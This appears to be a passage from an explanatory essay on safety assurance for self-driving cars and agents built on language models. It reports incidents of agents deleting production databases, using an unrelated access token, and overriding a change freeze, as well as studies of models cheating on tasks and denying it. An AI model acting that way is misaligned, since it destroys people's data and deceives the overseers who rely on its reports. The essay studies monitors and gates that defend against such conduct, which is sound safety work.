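Comparing safety by injuries takes fewer miles of driving than comparing it by deaths, because Americans suffer about 70 reported injuries for every road death. In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same places and on similar roads. Waymo's vehicles had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

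This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than people on those roads, even though Waymo employees did much of the research. It doesn't show that the cars obey every rule, since driving past a stopped school bus rarely injures anyone. It also provides little evidence about freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025. The company now claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes over more than 100 million miles.

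The evidence for Tesla is weaker. Its European filing reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, with the supervised system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy. The figures also measure the safety of the network and an attentive human together, not of the network alone. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

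Tesla attributes no collisions to the system in the 793,000 miles of European tests. With 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that the system causes fewer than one collision per 264,000 miles when Tesla's test drivers supervise it.

NHTSA is investigating both Tesla and Waymo. It has upgraded its inquiry into how Tesla's system handles poor visibility after nine crashes, one of them fatal. The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). Electrek reports a separate investigation into 58 incidents, including some in which Teslas ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. In October 2026 the agency also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition is based on three videos and reports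 no crashes. NHTSA is also examining a case in which a Waymo robotaxi struck and injured a child near a school in January.

These investigations can find specific faults that don't show up in an average crash rate. But they don't show which company is safer, because the fleets differ in size and drive on different roads, and only some of the cars have a supervising driver.

### Standards and safety cases

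Four standards cover different reasons an automated car might crash. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults, such as a failed memory chip, and programming mistakes. It grades functions by risk, from A to D, and requires developers to trace safety goals through to requirements and tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car can fully comply with the standard and still crash because it makes bad driving decisions.

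ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling the camera. Developers must look for conditions in which the intended design is inadequate, and reduce the risk from both known and unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI, covering data, training, testing and monitoring in use. It applies, for example, if the training data contained no overturned lorries.

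UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle. It lists topics that the safety case must address but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a passing score. For school buses, the top-level claim might be that the car never passes one illegally. That claim would rest on narrower ones, that the car detects the bus, decides to stop and stays stopped, each with its own evidence. These narrower claims correspond roughly to separate modules in a modular system but not in an end-to-end network, so most of the evidence for an end-to-end network has to come from testing the whole car. The developer must also monitor the safety case's assumptions after launch, and a school-bus violation on the road would show that part of the safety case was wrong.

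| Document | Main subject | Published or adopted |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware failures and software faults | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate performance without a fault | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | 2024, as a preliminary specification |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for an autonomous vehicle | First edition, 2020 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Adopted June 2026 |

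Regulation 185 gives the safety case legal weight. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 along with a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run a safety management system and demonstrate that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that they must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on performance after launch. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but calls them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

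Regulation 185 isn't in force yet, because governments have at least six months to object after the UN notifies them. The regulation suits learned systems because a manufacturer doesn't have to show which line of code implements which rule. But the result depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge a long argument written by the manufacturer seeking approval.

The United States doesn't apply UN approvals such as Regulation 185, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards didn't apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

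## Software agents built on language models: what carries over

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the database behind an online course platform while the platform's owner watched. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) is the owner's first-hand account. He was using Claude Code, an agent built on a language model, to move a second website onto the cloud servers he rented from Amazon. Such an agent issues tool calls (commands that other software carries out), reads the results, and then issues more. It is therefore a learned policy in a closed loop, with a company's computers as the plant.

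Grigorev managed the servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file listing what already exists. He had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform started creating everything a second time. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old file across, and he didn't notice when the agent replaced the current file with it. The agent then ran a command that deletes everything listed in the file, which now described the live platform. Two and a half years of homework and projects disappeared, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's engineers found one backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

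Like driving, system administration as a whole never had an analytic controller. Administrators type commands or write scripts, and they too delete things by mistake. But companies that switch from scripts to agents give up something close to traceable code, because a colleague can read a script before it runs, while an agent composes its commands as it goes.

### Run-time assurance for a database

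Nobody can verify a large language model the way they can verify a collision avoidance network with 300 neurons. The methods worth trying treat the learned part as untrusted. They need a measurable state, a model of what each action does, a definition of the unsafe states, a monitor that acts in time and a working backup.

A database's state is easier to measure than an aircraft's because a program can query the cloud provider for existing databases and count their rows without sensor noise. Grigorev's accident happened because Terraform relied on a file describing the state instead of checking it directly. A correct reading can also go out of date between the check and the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) separates changes that make an action unsafe from changes that don't matter, since a gate that reacted to both would block a lot of harmless work. For the most important checks,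 a database can lock the relevant records until the action is complete.

The effects of actions are harder to model. Grigorev hadn't expected the automatic backups to disappear with the database, although his request to Amazon was to delete everything. If an agent may run any program it writes, no general method can predict whether that program will delete a file. The monitor works only if the agent chooses from a fixed list of operations with known effects, such as restarting a server or deleting a particular copy.

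Some unsafe states are easy to define, such as one in which no copy of the customer data exists. Software also allows more time for safety checks. An aircraft keeps flying while its monitor computes, but a deletion has no effect until a server carries it out, so a gate can hold the request for a millisecond or for days.

The backup is usually simple too. If the gate blocks a deletion, the database stays as it was, much as a distillation column is safe once its valves close. But blocking an action halfway through a move between servers could leave customers with neither the old system nor the new one.

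### A gate that protects the last copy

Suppose the company stores copies of its database in a separate account, and a program restores each new copy to a spare server to confirm that it works. Call a copy that passes this test verified. The gate then applies two rules:

- delete the live database only if a verified copy exists
- delete a copy only if a newer verified copy exists

The newest verified copy cannot satisfy the second rule, so the gate never allows anyone to delete it. The proof is an induction, like the one for model-predictive control. A verified copy exists at the start, and every permitted action leaves the newest one in place, so a verified copy still exists after any number of actions. The proof requires no assumptions about the language model. At worst, the company loses whatever changed after the newest verified copy was made.

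Small differences in the rules matter. Suppose the second rule allowed an agent to delete a copy whenever any other copy existed. Two agents could then each ask, at the same moment, to delete a different one of the last two copies. Both checks would pass because the other copy still existed, and both copies would be deleted.

How much data could be lost depends on the backup and testing schedule. After the accident, Grigorev set up a system that makes a backup at 2 a.m., starts a test restore at about 3 a.m. and finishes it within half an hour. If a deletion came just before the next test finished, the latest verified copy would be about 25 and a half hours old. A stricter gate could stop all changes, make a fresh copy and test it before each deletion. Nothing would be lost, but every deletion would take at least half an hour.

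Restores can also break without anyone noticing, like the stuck shutdown valve in the chemical plant. If this happens once a year on average, the chance that the restore is broken when the company needs it is more than a third with yearly tests, but about one in 700 with nightly ones.

The gate doesn't stop an agent from destroying data by overwriting it, for example by replacing every customer's email address with a blank. Grigorev's nightly test counts the rows in a table, which overwriting doesn't change, so the damaged copy would pass. The second rule would then let someone delete the older, undamaged copies. A third rule could forbid deleting any copy less than 30 days old, which would protect against damage that somebody notices within 30 days.

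### Every route to deletion

The proof holds only if every deletion passes through the gate. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume contained both the live data and its backups.

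Railway, the hosting company, already had a suitable safeguard on its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Deletion requests sent directly to its programming interface took effect at once, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab. Crane had fallen back on a three-month-old backup when he wrote his account, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now also covers the programming interface.

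That closed only one route to data loss. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer describes wiping a live database with a command run inside the database. Someone replied that this was a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards apply to deleted volumes. An agent might also delete the key that decrypts the data, or set the storage to expire.

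Crane says every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, a developer's computer held a credential that could delete live data, and the agent could read it. The agent should hold only a credential for the gate, just as a learned autopilot may reach the controls only through its monitor.

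Written instructions are no substitute for enforced limits. The PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane rightly concluded from that case that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was written in the agent's instructions, but no software enforced it.

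### What a backup cannot undo

Deletion is one of the easier cases because a backup can reverse it. If the agent emails 10,000 customers that their accounts are closing, no backup can unsend the message. A gate can hold outgoing email for an hour or cap the agent at 50 messages a day. These measures limit how many bad messages go out, but not the harm each one does. Leaked data can't be recalled either, and every extra backup is another place it can leak from.

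Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. If a gate allows price cuts of up to 1 per cent, 69 of them halve the price. A running total fixes that problem, because the designer knows what to add up. Combinations of different actions are harder. An agent may need to read customer records and to email people outside the company, but doing one after the other can leak the records. The temporal logic used for shields can express a ban:

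G(read_records → G ¬send_outside)

In words, once the agent has read a customer record, it may never again email anyone outside the company. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop a support agent from replying to customers. A better rule would block only messages containing another customer's data, and to enforce it the gate needs a record of where each piece of text came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about sequences of actions on existing security benchmarks. It mainly found that the rules' value depends as much on what the record of the agent's actions contains as on what the rule language can express. Even with better records, as with the aircraft's altimeter, no monitor can reliably distinguish two situations that look almost the same in its data.

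Some harms are hard to specify in a rule. Suppose the company tells the agent to cut its cloud bill, and the agent switches off a server that has been idle for three weeks. The server may be abandoned, or it may run the payroll once a month. Switching off idle servers is permitted and usually right, and a rule protecting the payroll server helps only if someone remembered to include it.

### Enforcing rules on tool calls

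The simplest enforcement systems, such as AgentSpec and Progent (both 2025), check one tool call at a time against explicit conditions. In 2026, researchers added formal methods and tried to generate these conditions from written company policies.

Tests of agents without a gate show why one is needed. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that 36.8 per cent of a mid-sized model's data-changing calls broke the written policy, even on the more lenient reading of a clause about asking for confirmation. The same model was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Between 35 and 47 per cent of these attacks succeeded on simulated banking tasks.

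*NOMOS* turns a written policy into a gate that decides within microseconds and doesn't use a language model while running. The gate relies only on what the user has written and what the tools have returned, not on the model's claims. If the agent says a customer has confirmed a refund, the gate checks for the customer's message. This is a sensible precaution. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

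In *LEANGUARD* (November 2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues wrote the policy in the proof assistant Lean and used a gate to refuse calls that break it. They tested five models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. When each refusal included an explanation of which rule the call had broken, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without a gate. Refusals with no explanation gave worse results for four of the five models.

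*LEANGUARD* can also repair a call instead of blocking it. A search program looks for a similar call that still does what the user wanted, and proves that the policy allows it. This is the software version of a safety filter that replaces an unsafe thrust command with the nearest safe one. Closeness is harder to define for software calls than for thrust commands, which have a measurable distance between them. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a partial refund is close enough to a full one.

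A gate can even help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few short checks on a call's details and the database's contents can raise the success rate by preventing early mistakes that would make the task impossible. But success rates can mislead if they include tasks the agent completed by breaking a rule, so *The Verifier Tax* (2026) counts safe and unsafe successes separately.

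None of these results shows that the policy itself is right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules, which are deterministic but not proven complete. If the policy omits gift cards, a gate can enforce it perfectly and still let an agent give them away. The zero in the *LEANGUARD* experiment counts only violations of the Lean policy, so someone still has to compare that policy with what the company wants.

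Formal monitors can also raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a study in which they caught most attacks but flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. If one run in a thousand is an attack, that means about 293 false alarms for every real one, even if the monitor catches every attack. Staff who have to review every alarm will soon approve the flagged runs without reading them. The deletion gate avoids this problem because its condition is exact, and if a copy is missing, it can make one instead of calling a person.

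### A panel of models to approve changes

Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. This is safe if he reads carefully, but it gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes using a panel of language models as the reviewers. The agent submits a proposed change with supporting evidence. Models in different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, examine the proposal and cast signed votes. A separate gate carries out the change only if the votes meet a threshold, and some roles can veto it.

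The threshold rises with the possible harm, which they score as

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B·P, γI, λD)

Here B is the share of the system affected, P the level of access needed, I how irreversible the change is, D how sensitive the data is and U how incomplete the evidence is. All five lie between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the weights η, γ and λ. With η = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, a permanent deletion (I = 1) has an R₀ of at least 0.9, and if half the evidence is missing (U = 0.5), R is at least 0.92. A routine restart with R₀ = 0.1 and the same U has R = 0.28. Taking the maximum is a good choice because an average could hide one irreversible effect among several harmless ones.

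He and Yu prove that no change happens without valid votes from the correct panel, provided the gate controls every route and its keys stay secret. They don't claim to prove that an approved change is safe. They tested that instead on 500 simulated scenarios, where a single model approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, which hardly matters for a server.

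The improvement is large, but it depends on the models making different mistakes, as it did with the airport sign reader's two networks. If a misleading log entry fools every model in 5 per cent of cases, adding models can't bring the panel's error rate below 5 per cent. He and Yu measure such correlations and require a mix of model families, though they acknowledge that different families may share training data. The safety figures also exclude scenarios they classed as ambiguous, where a panel's judgement would be most valuable.

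A fixed rule would work better than a panel vote in some of their examples. In one, an agent fixes a connection fault by opening a database to the internet. A rule against public access to databases would block that every time. The panel is more useful for cases like the idle payroll server, where a reviewer might notice that the server was busy on the last day of each month.

### Keeping the model away from the controls

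In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues set out a research agenda for cars, drones and robots that use large general-purpose models. They argue that such a model should assist the system without controlling it directly. It might suggest a plan, or turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and relations, which they call a symbolic world model. Conventional software then checks the result, and a Simplex design guards the physical actions.

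Each connection between a learned part and the rest of the system would have a contract, which states the conditions the part requires and what its output should satisfy when they hold. A vision model's contract might cover daylight and require the model to report "unknown" at night instead of guessing. For the database agent, the equivalent would be to have the language model write a plan in a small, fixed vocabulary and an ordinary program execute it.

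This is an agenda rather than a tested system. Its main acknowledged difficulty is that the later checks are only as good as the perception before them, which also limits the following-distance proof for cars. This is less of a problem for a database agent, because its list of servers can come directly from the cloud provider.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this idea came from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In symbols, the verifier shows something like

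P(S holds | policy π, world model W) ≥ 1 − ε

where S is the specification and ε is a small risk that people have agreed to accept. These are the ingredients of a stability proof, with the world model in place of the pendulum's equation. The deletion gate is a tiny example in which ε is zero, W is a list of storage operations and S requires that a verified copy always exists.

There is disagreement about how far formal verification scales. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. He thinks the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough, such as the human body. Defenders can reply that the same limit applies to proofs about every analytic controller, and that engineers rely on those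 proofs because they have tested the models.

That reply is fair for a pendulum, because engineers can test its model by measuring a few quantities. Nobody has a comparable model of how 10,000 customers will react to an email. Supporters of the proposal suggest a cautious model, which allows for a range of outcomes instead of predicting one. This works when the range is narrow. If the model allows for any reaction from any reader, no email can be proved safe and the agent can't send one. The monitor with poor sensors had the same trade-off between safety and usefulness.

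A second objection is that nobody can write down what "harm" means. The reply to this objection is more convincing, because a specification doesn't have to include all of human ethics. A company can require that its agent never delete the last copy of a file and never spend more than £1,000 a day, and each requirement is useful by itself. But the guarantee covers only the listed harms, so calling the whole system "guaranteed safe" would be misleading.

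The third objection, that large networks are impossible to verify, is much weaker now because the verifier can check what the network produces, such as a plan or a short program, instead of the network itself. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and language models have become good at finding them. The main remaining obstacles are the world model and the specification. Progress on proofs doesn't remove them, since even a flawless proof gives little assurance if the model is wrong.

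### Proofs and measured rates

Where no proof is available, a company can at least measure how often a model misbehaves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20 models.

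Cheating here includes overstepping a boundary as well as fooling a scoring system. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A gate with a rule about shared files could have stopped the deletion, but the test measures what a model does when no such rule exists.

These rates are useful for choosing a model. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, though the ranking near the top is less certain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The rates don't transfer directly to a company's own work, which may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. They also can't support claims about very rare events, because of the 3/N bound. Each new version of a model requires new evidence.

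*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports of incidents, of which 622 involve destructive actions and 121 caused severe harm. The reports are unverified, and the list can't give an incident rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. It is still a good source of cases that a gate's designer might not have thought of.

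The rate of harm depends on both the gate and how often the model misbehaves, just as the accident rate in a chemical plant depends on both the shutdown system and how often it is needed. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a year and tries to destroy data in one out of every thousand, or ten times a year. If the gate covers the routes used in 95 per cent of attempts, the company loses data about once every two years. With a model that misbehaves a tenth as often, it loses data about once every 20 years. Covering the remaining routes would reduce the expected losses to zero with either model, apart from changes since the last copy. The gate can't stop a harmful email that no rule can recognise, so protection against such emails depends entirely on the model's rate of misbehaviour.
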